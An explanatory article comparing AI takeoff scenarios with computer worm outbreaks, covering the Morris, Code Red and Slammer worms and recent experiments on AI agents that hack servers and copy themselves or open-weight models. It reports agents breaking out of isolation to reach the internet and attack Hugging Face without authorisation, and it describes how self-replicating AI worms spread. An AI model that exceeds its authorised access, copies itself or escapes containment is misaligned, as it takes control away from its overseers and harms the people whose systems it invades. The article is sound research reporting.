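# How AI Takeoff Scenarios Compare with Failures of Conventional Software Security

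## What is being compared with what?

An AI takeoff is a period in which AI capability rises much faster than before because AI systems do much of the work of improving AI. Researchers disagree about whether one will happen, how long it would last and how dangerous it would be. People on all sides compare it with past computer failures. Some compare it to a computer worm, a program that copies itself from machine to machine without human help. Others compare it to automated processes that ran too fast for their operators to stop. If a takeoff resembles those failures closely enough, much of the defence against it already exists.

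### Good's argument and the loop inside it

The case for expecting a takeoff goes back to I. J. Good's *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which imagines a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can. Those machines would design still better ones, and this "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

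Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built early because he thought human survival depended on it. He also thought it more likely than not that one would exist before the twentieth century ended, and he was wrong about the date. His argument that such a machine would design even better ones doesn't depend on the date, but it includes no reason why each step should be quick or why each gain should be as large as the one before.

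Later writers gave the name recursive self-improvement to the loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then helps more. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement as the mechanism, an intelligence explosion as the process it drives, and a "singularity" as the supposed end state. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), "self" means only that the process feeds back into itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise allows for a loop made up of AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and computers, in which no program rewrites its own code. A worm, by contrast, is a single program that copies itself.

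People also disagree about how much of the work AI must do before the term "recursive self-improvement" applies. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reserves the term in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) for a system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds, "We are not there yet". The philosopher Toby Ord, in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), uses it for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, including cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In October 2026, the game theorist Vincent Conitzer joined a working group to list the conditions under which going ahead with recursive self-improvement would make sense. He writes in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) that the members soon found they had to define the term more clearly. He asks whether it counts if humans still do some of the steps, which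 he notes already seems true today, or if they only supply hardware and approve each proposal, perhaps without understanding it.

The loop is therefore already running by Ord's definition but not by Anthropic's. The underlying facts are less disputed. Anthropic reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites another Anthropic figure, that the share of research and development work AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. Neither figure establishes a takeoff because, as *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out, more AI participation does not by itself show that each round of improvement adds to the capacity for the next. Chan and colleagues judge that the productivity gains had not yet been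 large enough to set off an intelligence explosion, though they think newer systems are probably getting close.

Chan and colleagues use "intelligence explosion" to mean an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They focus on one driven by better software alone, with no new chips. A laboratory can use an improved model for research almost immediately, but it usually has to wait years for factories to produce better hardware.

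Misalignment is a difference between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users want. For example, a programmer asks an AI to make a failing test pass, and the AI deletes the test. Misalignment can occur without a takeoff, and a takeoff could in principle produce systems that do exactly what their makers want. People worry most about the two together, because a misaligned system that helps build its successors could shape them. Ord raises the possibility that a single unaligned AI could deliberately corrupt every later one. Good's proviso about docility concerned the same problem, though he gave no method for meeting it.

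### Fast and slow

Fast and slow takeoff scenarios differ in how much time the world gets to react. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom measured the time from AI of roughly human level to AI far beyond it. AI Impacts' *Precedents for economic n-year doubling before 4n-year doubling* summarizes his scheme as minutes to days for a fast takeoff, months or years for a moderate one, and decades or centuries for a slow one. LessWrong's *AI Takeoff*, a reference entry on a forum that has hosted much of the debate, uses "hard" to mean fast and applies it to a rise over several months, which Bostrom would call moderate.

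In *Takeoff speeds* (2018), the AI researcher Paul Christiano argued that a slow takeoff was more likely. He called a takeoff slow if world output completes a doubling within four years before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling is fast by everyday standards, since it means growth of about 19% a year. AI Impacts searched estimates of past world output for faster transitions of this kind and found two apparent cases, both before 3000 BC, though the records for the earlier one are very sparse.

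The two measures can give different results for the same events. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a takeoff that happens quickly inside AI laboratories while the wider economy barely changes. This takeoff would be fast by Bostrom's measure of elapsed time but would not show up in Christiano's economic figures, at least for a while. Outsiders would see little of what was happening.

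Ajeya Cotra, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, prefers to ask how fast physical technology would advance once AI could do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers. On the fast view, software improvements alone produce vastly superhuman AI within months, while batteries, materials and spacecraft improve little. Centuries' worth of progress in such technology then arrives in months, weeks or even days. On the slow view, AI's self-improvement also needs robots and factories to build the hardware, so people outside the laboratories see the takeoff coming. The world still becomes unrecognisable within years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect no takeoff at all, only modestly faster research.

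*Distinguishing definitions of takeoff* also describes an older disagreement about how concentrated a takeoff would be. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, expected a single system to outgrow the world's ability to control it. The economist Robin Hanson expected the gains to be spread across many projects, though he still thought machine intelligence could make the economy double in months.

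### An office under attack

A hypothetical example makes the vocabulary of computer security easier to follow. A small accounting firm has twelve desktop computers, a server that holds everyone's files, and a payroll machine that can send money.

The firm's file-sharing program has a flaw. When it receives a file name longer than its programmers allowed for, the extra characters spill into a part of memory where the computer treats them as instructions. A flaw like this is called a vulnerability, and a way of using it to gain access is called an exploit. Here the exploit is a message with an overlong file name whose extra characters give the sender control of the machine. On Tuesday the program's maker releases a patch, an update that makes the program check the length first, but the firm's part-time technician doesn't come in until Friday.

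On Wednesday a worm reaches one of the desktops. It tries the addresses of the other machines, sends the exploit to each one that answers, and copies itself across. Every newly infected machine then does the same. Nobody has to click on anything. The worm also doesn't need to attach itself to another program, which distinguishes it from a virus, according to IEEE, the engineers' professional association. An official US definition, in the IADC Lexicon's *Worm* entry, calls it "self-replicating, self-propagating, self-contained". The technician's patching timetable is a common weakness. According to IEEE's *Computer worms*, worms consistently exploit known vulnerabilities for which patches already exist. It also recommends dividing a network into segments, so that a worm on the desktops cannot easily reach the payroll machine.

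The firm also opens email attachments in a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside it. A sandboxed program usually cannot reach the files or the network, according to *Sandbox*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute NIST. But a sandbox is software too and may have vulnerabilities of its own.

The other protection is least privilege, the rule that a person or program gets only the access its task needs. The receptionist's account can open the calendar but not the payroll. If the worm takes over that account, it gets the calendar but needs another exploit to go further. NIST's *least privilege* entry applies the rule to processes that act on a user's behalf as well as to users, so it would cover an AI assistant with the receptionist's login. The rule cannot stop people from misusing access that their job requires.

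Patching, segmentation, sandboxes and least privilege are part of security engineering, the discipline of building systems that keep working as intended under attack.

### Three ways for an office to fail

The worm is a self-spreading attack. Somebody wrote it to get into other people's computers, and it needs a weakness at each new machine.

Suppose two of the accountants switch on automatic email replies before going on holiday, and one emails the other just before leaving. The two accounts then keep answering each other, and by Monday the messages have filled the server. This is runaway automation, in which an automated process keeps acting beyond what its operators intended and faster than they can stop it, usually because of a feedback loop. There is no attacker to keep out, and each program does what its author wrote.

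Finally, suppose the bookkeeper, who runs the payroll, adds an employee who does not exist and collects the salary. INSA's *Categories of Insider Threats* would class this as insider fraud. The bookkeeper did not use an exploit or exceed any permissions. The Department of Homeland Security's *Risks to US Critical Infrastructure from Insider Threat* (2013) explains that such people are hard to stop because they know where the organisation is weak and may have created the weakness on purpose. It is also hard to predict what will turn a trusted employee malicious.

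Security specialists have long treated these kinds of trouble separately. SEI (2010), from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, distinguishes deliberate acts from inadvertent ones, and both from failures of technology and internal processes. The categories overlap somewhat. INSA also has a category for insiders who cause harm unintentionally, such as by falling for a phishing email.

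An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to take many steps with little human direction. It can fit all of these categories at once. If the accounting firm gives an agent the payroll login, the agent has trusted access, as the bookkeeper does. It acts without waiting for anyone, like the automatic replies. If it can also copy its own files to another computer and run them there, it can spread. Two people can therefore agree that AI risk is "like" a conventional computer failure while thinking of different kinds of failure.

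### Three claims

Much of the argument about takeoff and security runs together three claims that need separate evidence.

The growth claim is that AI capability in a takeoff would follow a curve of the same shape as the number of machines infected by a computer worm. Each infected machine infects others, so early in an outbreak the number doubles over a roughly constant time. The curve flattens later, when few vulnerable machines remain. A takeoff lasting years could still satisfy the claim, which concerns the shape of the curve rather than its speed. Feedback can also produce other shapes. Ord distinguishes steady doubling from growth in which each doubling comes sooner than the last, and from improvement that peters out.

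The route claim is that a dangerous AI would do its harm through ordinary security failures: unpatched flaws, stolen passwords and overly broad permissions. Chan and colleagues describe such an incident, in which OpenAI had given roughly 1,200 agents a set of hacking tests to complete in isolation from one another. Agents in the group coordinated over a makeshift message board, obtained internet access without authorisation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Unauthorised access and break-ins are familiar to any security team, although these attackers were of a new kind. How widely the claim applies depends on the kind of AI. It is easiest to picture for the lowest of three levels that Conitzer describes, a supercharged version of present AI that hacks and proves theorems with far more ease. At the second level, AI runs factories and robots by itself, and at the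 third, its way of seeing the world is beyond human understanding.

The sufficiency claim is that ordinary security engineering is therefore enough to keep a takeoff from ending in disaster. Conitzer's working group listed conditions for going ahead in a spreadsheet. They ranged from concrete ones, such as reducing cyber vulnerabilities, to demanding ones, such as a deep understanding of how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity. Someone who accepts the sufficiency claim could drop the alignment condition.

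Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose AI capability doubles every few months and then levels off, as an outbreak does. Companies and governments hand decisions to the systems by proper procedure, without any break-in, and the systems turn out to pursue something nobody wanted. The growth claim is true here, but the route claim is false because no security failure occurred, and the sufficiency claim is false because there was no vulnerability to fix.

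Or suppose AI capability grows slowly over decades, with nothing like an outbreak, and a misaligned agent gets into the accounting firm's payroll machine through the flaw that the technician had put off patching until Friday. In this case, the growth claim is false, but the route claim is true. The sufficiency claim is also true if patching promptly and restricting permissions tightly would have stopped this agent and all others like it.

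If the agents in that second world could find flaws faster than anyone could patch them, the route claim would still be true, since the flaws would be as ordinary as before, but the sufficiency claim would be false. The "therefore" in the sufficiency claim depends on a further premise, that defenders can patch the flaws in time. Whether they can is unsettled. Anthropic says that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities in the first weeks of one project, and that the bottleneck in cyber defence has already moved from finding flaws to patching them.

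The sufficiency claim can also be true without the route claim. An AI might devise a new form of attack that exploits none of the usual failures. Isolating the AI, one of the oldest security precautions, would still keep the attack from reaching anyone, provided that its computer had no connection to any other and its operators acted on nothing it produced.

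## How did computer worms outrun the people trying to stop them?

The worm reached the accounting firm on Wednesday, two days before the technician did. Big outbreaks on the real internet often followed the same pattern, except that the patch had sometimes been available for months. The mathematics behind the growth claim also comes from these outbreaks, because researchers measured two of them, Code Red and Slammer, closely enough to fit an equation to the spread.

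### The Morris worm, 1988

Robert Tappan Morris was a first-year graduate student in computer science at Cornell when he released a worm onto the networks that linked American universities, laboratories and military sites. According to *United States v. Morris* (1991), the Second Circuit ruling that upheld his conviction, he meant to show how poor the security of those networks was. He wanted the worm to spread widely, use little computing time and go unnoticed.

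To go unnoticed, the Morris worm had to avoid piling up on one machine, since every extra copy takes processing time and enough copies will stop the machine. Morris therefore had the worm check for an existing copy before installing itself. But he worried that other programmers would set their machines to falsely report an existing copy, so he had the worm install itself anyway one time in seven. He also designed each copy not to survive a shutdown, which typically happened every week or two. This would have cleared the extra copies, but the worm returned to the same machines more often than he expected.

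He was badly wrong. *The Internet Worm Incident* (Spafford, 1991) lists a machine in the University of Chicago's physics department that logged more than 225 attempted infections in seven and a half hours, all from Cornell. If every attempt had succeeded, the one-in-seven rule would have left about 32 copies running. Spafford, a computer scientist at Purdue University, thought this rule was probably the main reason machines became overloaded, though in his reading of the code one copy in seven skipped the check and became "immortal". He also found that the check could fail on a heavily loaded machine, so copies that should have quit kept running and added to the load.

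The worm was running by about 6 p.m. on 2 November. It reached the University of Utah's gateway machine shortly before midnight. The machine's load average, a measure of how many programs are waiting to run, was normally under 10 but rose to 100 within the hour. Princeton's main computer crashed when its load average reached 68.

The people trying to stop the worm depended on the same network it was clogging. Morris contacted a friend at Harvard, who posted an anonymous warning at 3:34 a.m. with brief instructions for stopping it, but the warning took well over 24 hours to get through. Spafford's machines were so overloaded that morning that he couldn't read the email telling him about the worm, and he blamed a hardware fault. Some sites disconnected for safety, which cut them off from the fixes. The first patch went out before 6 a.m. but closed only one of the flaws the worm used, and that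 afternoon Purdue's staff found patched machines infected again. People at Berkeley and MIT had known for more than 12 hours that closing that flaw was not enough, but they had not publicised it.

Even so, university experts had cleared the worm from most sites by the evening of 4 November. Nobody knows how many machines it infected. *Virus Highlights Need for Improved Internet Management* (1989), a report by the US Congress's auditors, the GAO, traces the usual figure of 6,000 to an estimate that the worm had infected 10% of the machines at MIT. Someone reportedly applied that percentage to the whole internet, which had about 60,000 computers. A Harvard researcher who questioned users thought 1,000 to 3,000 was more accurate and put the losses between $100,000 and $10 million. The losses were mostly staff time, because the worm did not destroy or alter files.

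Morris received probation, community service and a fine of $10,050. He argued on appeal that prosecutors should have had to prove he meant to cause harm. The court held that they only had to prove he meant to get into the computers.

### Code Red and the logistic curve

On 18 June 2001 the security company eEye disclosed a flaw in Microsoft's web server software, and Microsoft released a patch eight days later. The first Code Red worm appeared on 12 July and spread slowly because of a programming mistake. Each copy generated random internet addresses to attack, but all the copies started their generators from the same fixed numbers, so they produced the same lists and kept trying machines that earlier copies had already tried.

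A version without the mistake began to spread on 19 July. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy counted more than 359,000 infected machines in under 14 hours, with over 2,000 new ones a minute at the peak. Administrators could remove the worm by restarting a machine, but the flaw remained, and many machines were reinfected while the patch was still installing.

The worm's author is unknown, but its code shows part of its purpose. On the 20th of each month, infected machines were to stop spreading the worm and flood the White House website with traffic. *The Spread of the Code-Red Worm (CRv2)* (Moore and Shannon, 2001) explains that defenders could easily disable this attack because it targeted one fixed numerical address. The built-in date also ended the first outbreak, because the copies stopped looking for new machines to infect at midnight UTC. Growth was already slowing by then. The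 worm did little harm to the machines themselves. One estimate of the recovery cost, including later strains, is $2.6 billion.

That same night Stuart Staniford, of the firm Silicon Defense, worked out an equation for the spread. Staniford (2001), in *Code-Red*, an email to a security mailing list, offered it as "late night, hasty math", but it turned out to fit the data reasonably well. Let *i* be the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected. Let *K* be the number of machines that each infected one can find and infect per hour at the start, when nearly all the others are still clean. Then

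di/dt = K i (1 − i)

The left-hand side is how fast the infected share grows. On the right, K i is the rate at which infected machines find vulnerable ones, and 1 − i is the fraction of the machines found that are not yet infected. When the worm has infected 1% of the machines, 99 finds in 100 produce a new infection, but at 90% only 10 in 100 do. The result is the S-shaped logistic curve of the growth claim, which is steepest when half the machines are infected. The early doubling time is 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by K.

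Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted an initial growth rate (K) of 1.8 per hour to the Code Red scans that one organisation received on 19 July 2001, which gives a doubling time of 23 minutes (*How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*). *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) puts Code Red's doubling time at 37 minutes, so the early growth rate is uncertain even for an outbreak that several groups recorded.

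The equation assumes, for simplicity, that the number of vulnerable machines stays fixed, that every infected machine scans equally fast and chooses targets at random, and that nobody cleans a machine during the outbreak. K depends on how fast each copy scans and on the fraction of internet addresses that belong to vulnerable machines. Patching therefore leaves fewer machines to infect and slows the worm's search for the rest.

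Code Red provided a test of this when it started spreading again on 1 August. K had fallen to about 0.7. Since the worm's code had not changed, Staniford and colleagues inferred that the number of vulnerable machines had fallen to a little less than 40% of its earlier level, and they credited patching. Moore and colleagues also credited patching, but their *Code-Red* study found a much smaller drop, with about 275,000 infected addresses that day, roughly three-quarters of the July total.

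### Slammer's ten minutes

Slammer began spreading shortly before 05:30 UTC on Saturday 25 January 2003, through a flaw in Microsoft's database software that the company had patched about six months earlier. Its author and purpose are unknown. The code contained nothing meant to harm the machines it infected, but one of the researchers, quoted by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, said a slightly larger version could have erased their hard drives.

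The Slammer worm was 376 bytes long, about the length of a short paragraph, and fitted into a single packet. It needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its internet connection allowed. Code Red had to open a connection to each address and wait for a reply. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer SQL Worm* estimates that each machine infected with Code Red made about 6 scans a second, while those infected with Slammer averaged about 4,000 early in the worm's spread.

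Moore, Paxson and colleagues found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (2003) that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds (±1 second) in the first minute. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16.2 doublings, or 2 minutes and 18 seconds at that rate. The table shows this steady doubling from a single machine and the number of scans the copies would send if each kept up the early average.

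| Time (min:sec) | Doublings | Infected machines | Scans per second, at 4,000 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0:00 | 0 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0:34 | 4 | 16 | 64,000 |
| 1:08 | 8 | 256 | 1 million |
| 1:42 | 12 | 4,096 | 16 million |
| 2:16 | 16 | 65,536 | 262 million |

The logistic equation predicts slightly slower spread, because later scans increasingly hit already infected machines. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, the worm would have infected half of them at 2:18 and 90% at about 2:45.

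The real outbreak took longer. Moore and colleagues report that Slammer infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes, and they recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half-hour, which they regard as a lower bound. The spread was slower because the worm's total scanning rate across the internet never got near the 262 million a second in the table's last column. It peaked at a little over 55 million, after about three minutes. Fewer than 14,000 copies scanning at the early average would produce that rate, and the steady-doubling calculation reaches 14,000 copies just before the two-minute mark. From then on, new copies were mostly competing with existing ones for the same connections. Spread over 75,000 machines, the peak works out at about 730 scans a second each, less than a fifth of the early average, so K, which the equation treats as constant, had fallen sharply.

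Once the network was full, the number of new infections depended on how much traffic it could carry, and extra copies of the worm hardly mattered. At 55 million random scans a second, each of the internet's 4.3 billion addresses would receive a scan about every 78 seconds. At that rate, the worm would reach 90% of its targets five or six minutes after release. Actual coverage was less even because some links were saturated and some networks shut down under the load. Moore and colleagues estimated that at its peak rate the worm needed a little over ten minutes to scan 90% of the internet. They could not time individual infections precisely, so "within 10 minutes" is an upper limit.

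Moore and colleagues treat the 8.5-second doubling time as equivalent to each copy infecting seven machines a minute. But new copies start scanning at once, so seven a minute gives a doubling time of about 6 seconds in the logistic equation. Using 4,000 scans a second and 75,000 vulnerable machines gives about 10 seconds. This makes little difference to the comparison, because with any of these doubling times an unhindered Slammer would have infected half its targets in under three minutes.

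The congestion that slowed the worm also caused most of the damage. Airlines cancelled flights, part of Bank of America's cash-machine network failed, and emergency-call staff in Bellevue, Washington, lost their data-entry terminals. Many sites began blocking the worm's traffic within an hour, and Weaver and colleagues date a substantial response to two or three hours after the start. This was fast by human standards and relieved the congestion, but the worm had infected nearly every vulnerable machine long before, so the response did not limit the spread. The defenders were also lucky that Slammer used a channel that few important services needed. Blocking web traffic in the same way could have done more harm than the worm. Weaver and colleagues estimated that defenders had between 30 seconds and a minute to act, so only an automatic defence could have been fast enough.

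### The attacks of 2017

Blocked networks recover fairly quickly. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), Halstead and Righetti (2026) are more concerned with worms that encrypt, wipe or corrupt data. Their main examples are WannaCry and NotPetya, which they consider plausibly the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever.

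WannaCry and NotPetya both used exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. A group called the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploits in April 2017, and both attacks followed within two months. WannaCry spread for seven hours before an accidental kill switch in its code halted it. NotPetya was a Russian attack on Ukraine. Its designers tried to limit the damage to that country, but the limit failed, as it had with Morris's worm, and NotPetya did severe harm around the world.

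Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry caused about $1 billion in damage and NotPetya about $10 billion. They think modest changes to the code could have raised either figure to something like $100 billion. These are all order-of-magnitude estimates, and figures for different worms are too rough to compare closely. At face value, the figures imply that Code Red and its successors cost more than WannaCry, although Code Red itself did little harm to the machines it infected. Halstead and Righetti found many published estimates for past worms unreliable.

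By 2017, large worms had become unusual. From 1998 to 2005, individual hackers regularly released worms that infected anywhere from thousands to tens of millions of machines. Such attacks have been far less frequent since, and states have carried out the recent major ones. Halstead and Righetti attribute the change to better security. The security researcher Chris Rohlf places the decline somewhat later. In *AI Replication* (2024), he names several technical causes, including faster patching, better detection, a more varied mix of software on the internet, and operating systems that randomize memory layout so attackers cannot rely on finding things in the same place. He also argues that attackers' goals changed, because good exploits became valuable for espionage and crime, and using one in a conspicuous worm would expose it.

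This history lends some support to the sufficiency claim. Most of the people who could once release a major worm no longer can, in large part because of ordinary engineering. But some of the decline came from attackers choosing to be quiet, and they could reverse that choice. The protection also depends on a particular skill being scarce. Halstead and Righetti argue that the hardest part of building a data-damaging worm is developing an exploit that works against widely used software, gives extensive control and needs no action by the victim. The 2017 leak gave other attackers ready-made exploits of this kind.

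### What the equation leaves out

If AI capability really did double at a steady rate, it would resemble the worm's early spread in staying small for most of its growth. On the simple calculation, Slammer needed 13 of its 16 doublings to reach its first 10,000 machines, and only three more to reach the other 65,000. People who waited for the first 10,000 infections before responding would have had 25 seconds left. If AI capability doubled every four months, three doublings would take a year, which is long enough for a deliberate response, provided that somebody is measuring the right thing.

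The flattening of a worm's growth curve is much harder to apply to an AI takeoff. A worm's limit is the number of vulnerable machines, which someone could in principle count in advance, but nobody can make a comparable count of the improvements still available to AI software. A takeoff might also reach another limit before those improvements run out, as Slammer did when it used up the network's bandwidth after infecting perhaps a fifth of its eventual victims.

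The larger difference is that none of these worms got better at spreading as it spread. K is constant in the logistic equation, and in practice Slammer's fell. Under recursive self-improvement, growth itself would keep raising something like K, and the equation has no term for that. Code Red improved once, but only because someone released a second version. Slammer's code for generating random addresses had two mistakes that limited each copy to part of the internet, and every later copy had the same mistakes.

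## What changes when a worm can reason?

The worm at the accounting firm had only one exploit, so installing the patch promptly would have stopped it. Suppose the worm carries a language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, and uses it to study each computer and plan a way in. When this worm finds the file-sharing program patched, it looks for another weakness. Perhaps the payroll machine still has its factory password, or the receptionist uses the same password everywhere. An update can't fix either problem, because neither is a flaw in the software.

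*AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard et al., 2026) distinguishes the "encoded logic" of conventional worms from the "generated logic" of AI-driven ones. A conventional worm can carry several exploits, as Morris's did, but its author chooses them before release, so defenders can eventually fix every flaw it uses. An AI-driven worm writes its attack after examining the target and can write another if the first fails. Fixing one flaw still removes one way in, but it protects the machine only if the worm can't find another.

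AI can also help people write conventional worms. In September 2026 Calif Research demonstrated WeWorm, which spreads through calls on the messaging app WeChat even if nobody answers. In an announcement quoted by Willison (2026), the team says that with AI's help it wrote the first working exploit in about two days and the worm in another week. Such work used to take a larger team months. This weakens the protection that Halstead and Righetti attributed to the scarcity of skilled exploit writers. But WeWorm does not reason, and patching the flaw it exploits would stop it.

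A worm that reasons needs somewhere to run its model. If it relied on a company's online service, the company could cut it off, so most of the experiments use an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run. Weights, or parameters, are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model. The worm copies them to the victim's machine along with its own code, and the new copy can then reason without an outside service. A prompt worm, by contrast, is only a piece of text that gets one AI assistant to pass it on to the next, and the victims' assistants do all the reasoning.

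### Copying without breaking in

*Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) describes the earliest of these experiments. Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai told 32 AI systems to copy themselves to another machine. Each system was given access to the target, so it did not have to break in, but it had no instructions on how to copy itself. To succeed, it had to leave behind a working copy that would keep running if the original stopped. Eleven of the 32 systems succeeded at least once in ten tries. Larger models did better, with success rising from 10% for one with 14 billion parameters to 70% for one with 123 billion.

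The "other machine" was a software container on a single physical server. The experiment tested the installation of complicated software, which is only one of the obstacles a worm faces. The UK's AI Security Institute tested seven leading models on a wider set of tasks, called RepliBench, and found that they could not yet do everything self-replication requires. They were good at obtaining computing power but struggled to install copies of themselves on it and to keep their access.

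### Hacking first

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) at the nonprofit Palisade Research told AI agents to break into a server through a deliberately vulnerable web application and set up a working model there. The success rate of Anthropic's models rose over three releases, from 6% for Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) to 81% for Opus 4.6 (February 2026). The rate for OpenAI's models rose from zero to 33%. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused the task, as GPT-5.4 did in 46 of 82 runs.

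The jump from 6% to 81% is easy to misread as a jump in hacking ability. Air and colleagues recorded how far each run got:

| Model | Runs without refusal | Took control of the server | Copied the weights | Left a working model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4 | 36 | 36 | 8 | 2 |
| Opus 4.5 | 37 | 37 | 32 | 6 |
| Opus 4.6 | 36 | 35 | 35 | 29 |

Even the oldest model broke in every time, so the targets were too easy to show whether the newer models were better at hacking. Nearly all the improvement was in the steps after the break-in, which were moving a very large set of files and getting a model to run on an unfamiliar machine.

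The Claude models installed copies of Qwen3.5-122B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, rather than of themselves, because they have no access to their own weights. Qwen models did copy themselves, but less reliably. The best of them, with 27 billion parameters, succeeded in 16 of 48 runs on a single high-end GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI models.

A worm keeps spreading only if each copy makes more than one further copy on average. At Opus 4's success rate, a copy would have to attack more than 18 such servers to do that, while at Opus 4.6's rate two would be enough. The copies also have to be able to do what the original did. In one demonstration, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen model spread from a machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, using a different flaw at each step and without human intervention. But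 with the larger Qwen model, success fell from 19% on the first server to 9% on the second and 6% on the third. Each server had a different flaw, so the decline may reflect harder targets rather than less capable copies.

Air and colleagues report that they made the task easier by giving the agent the target's address, planting one simple flaw in each application, leaving out the usual defences and storing login details where real applications rarely keep them. They expect the main bottleneck in the wild to be finding reachable, vulnerable servers with suitable GPUs, but they did not test this. One of the outside experts in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* thought the trend was the new part.

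The copying is also easy to notice. The larger Qwen model's weights take up about 119 gigabytes, more than 300 million times the size of Slammer. Sending them over a 100-megabit-per-second connection would take more than two and a half hours, which a small office might well spot. Air and colleagues point out that companies that work with AI routinely move files this large, so the traffic would stand out less on the machines best suited to running the copies.

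### Seven days on 33 machines

A University of Toronto-led study by Guan and colleagues came closest to an actual outbreak. They built an isolated imitation company network of 33 virtual machines, which stood in for servers, office computers and small connected devices. They released an AI-driven worm from one machine, let it run unattended for seven days, and repeated the experiment 15 times. On average, the worm correctly identified the flaw in 31.3 machines, took control of 23.1 and installed a running copy of itself on 20.4, or 62% of the network. In some runs it reached a seventh generation of copies.

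The worm used an ordinary open-weight model from 2025, small enough to run on one high-end GPU. Copies on machines without a GPU sent their prompts to infected machines that had one, so even a cheap device could launch attacks.

The worm's attempts to exploit a machine succeeded 44% of the time, and most of the failed attempts used a sensible approach but faulty code. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, put the chance of a complete attack succeeding at about 37%. When one copy of the worm failed against a machine, another tried later, often with a different plan, which made up for the frequent failures.

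The worm could also use flaws that became public after its model's training ended. Guan and colleagues set up three machines with flaws disclosed in April and May 2026 and let the worm look up the published information. It took full control in 41 of 67 attempts. Slammer's author had about six months between Microsoft's patch and the attack. An AI-driven worm that was already spreading could start using a new flaw within days of its disclosure, without anyone writing a new version.

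The 62% figure is weak evidence of what would happen in a real company. Guan and colleagues put at least one exploitable flaw on every machine. They installed no antivirus software or active firewalls, and every machine could reach every other, so the network had none of the segmentation that IEEE recommends. But the worm made no effort to hide. The researchers deliberately left out features that would have made it stealthier, and a criminal would have no reason to do the same.

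Guan and colleagues also gave the worm ready-made tools for installing itself, which worked on 88% of the machines it had taken over. In the main experiment, all the copies used a shared pool of GPUs supplied by the laboratory, so no copy had to set up its own model. In a separate test on machines that had GPUs, the worm set up its own model in 22 of 32 attempts. The researchers acknowledge that a worm starting with a single GPU might have spread more slowly.

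The number of infected machines rose linearly at first, whereas the logistic equation predicts accelerating growth at the start of an outbreak. The worm took about five days to reach half the network. A network of 33 machines allows only five doublings, so a pattern would be hard to see, and the shared GPUs may have limited all the copies at once. Still, the best experiment on an AI-driven worm does not show the steady doubling of Code Red and Slammer, on which the growth claim is based.

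### Fifteen television boxes

A worm that needs a high-end GPU can run on far fewer machines than Slammer could. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, which Anthropic published on 12 October, Zhou and Freeman (2026) asked whether cheap household devices would be enough. They concluded that small models "may be months away" from being able to spread across such devices.

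*A language model on the computer that runs my lights* (Saxton, 2026) describes running a model with 26 billion parameters across 15 off-brand Android television boxes that cost about $55 each, since no single box had enough memory. The model produced 0.39 tokens (words or parts of words) a second. At that speed, a plan of 1,000 tokens takes about 43 minutes to write, and a hundred such plans take three days. The Toronto worm called its model hundreds of times for each target.

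In a separate test, the researchers set up eight cloud computers to behave like Android devices and put a worm on one of them. Its task was to find the others, copy itself to them and get a model running on each. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices* that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models could do many of the steps but couldn't combine them.

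GLM-5.2, the model that completed the test, is far too big for the devices in the warning. Tom's Hardware puts it at around 744 billion parameters, which would fill the entire memory of more than 90 of the television boxes even at half a byte per parameter. The models that might fit on those devices failed the test. The warning therefore depends on a forecast by Zhou and Freeman, who estimate that small models will match GLM-5.2 at this task by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at their past rate.

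Saxton tried a much smaller model, with a billion parameters, on the cheap computer that controls the lights in his house. He gave it a list of three devices it could operate. It followed his rules at first, then tried to switch on a garage light that was not on the list and does not exist. One home experiment proves little about worms, but it's a fair illustration of the mistakes a small model can make over several steps.

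Gregory Kurtzer, the founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, rejected Anthropic's conclusion. He pointed out that the researchers' own software had launched the AI programs, that the researchers had told them to spread, and that the target machines required no password. He argued that the experiment was "engineered to succeed" and still failed to demonstrate its headline claim.

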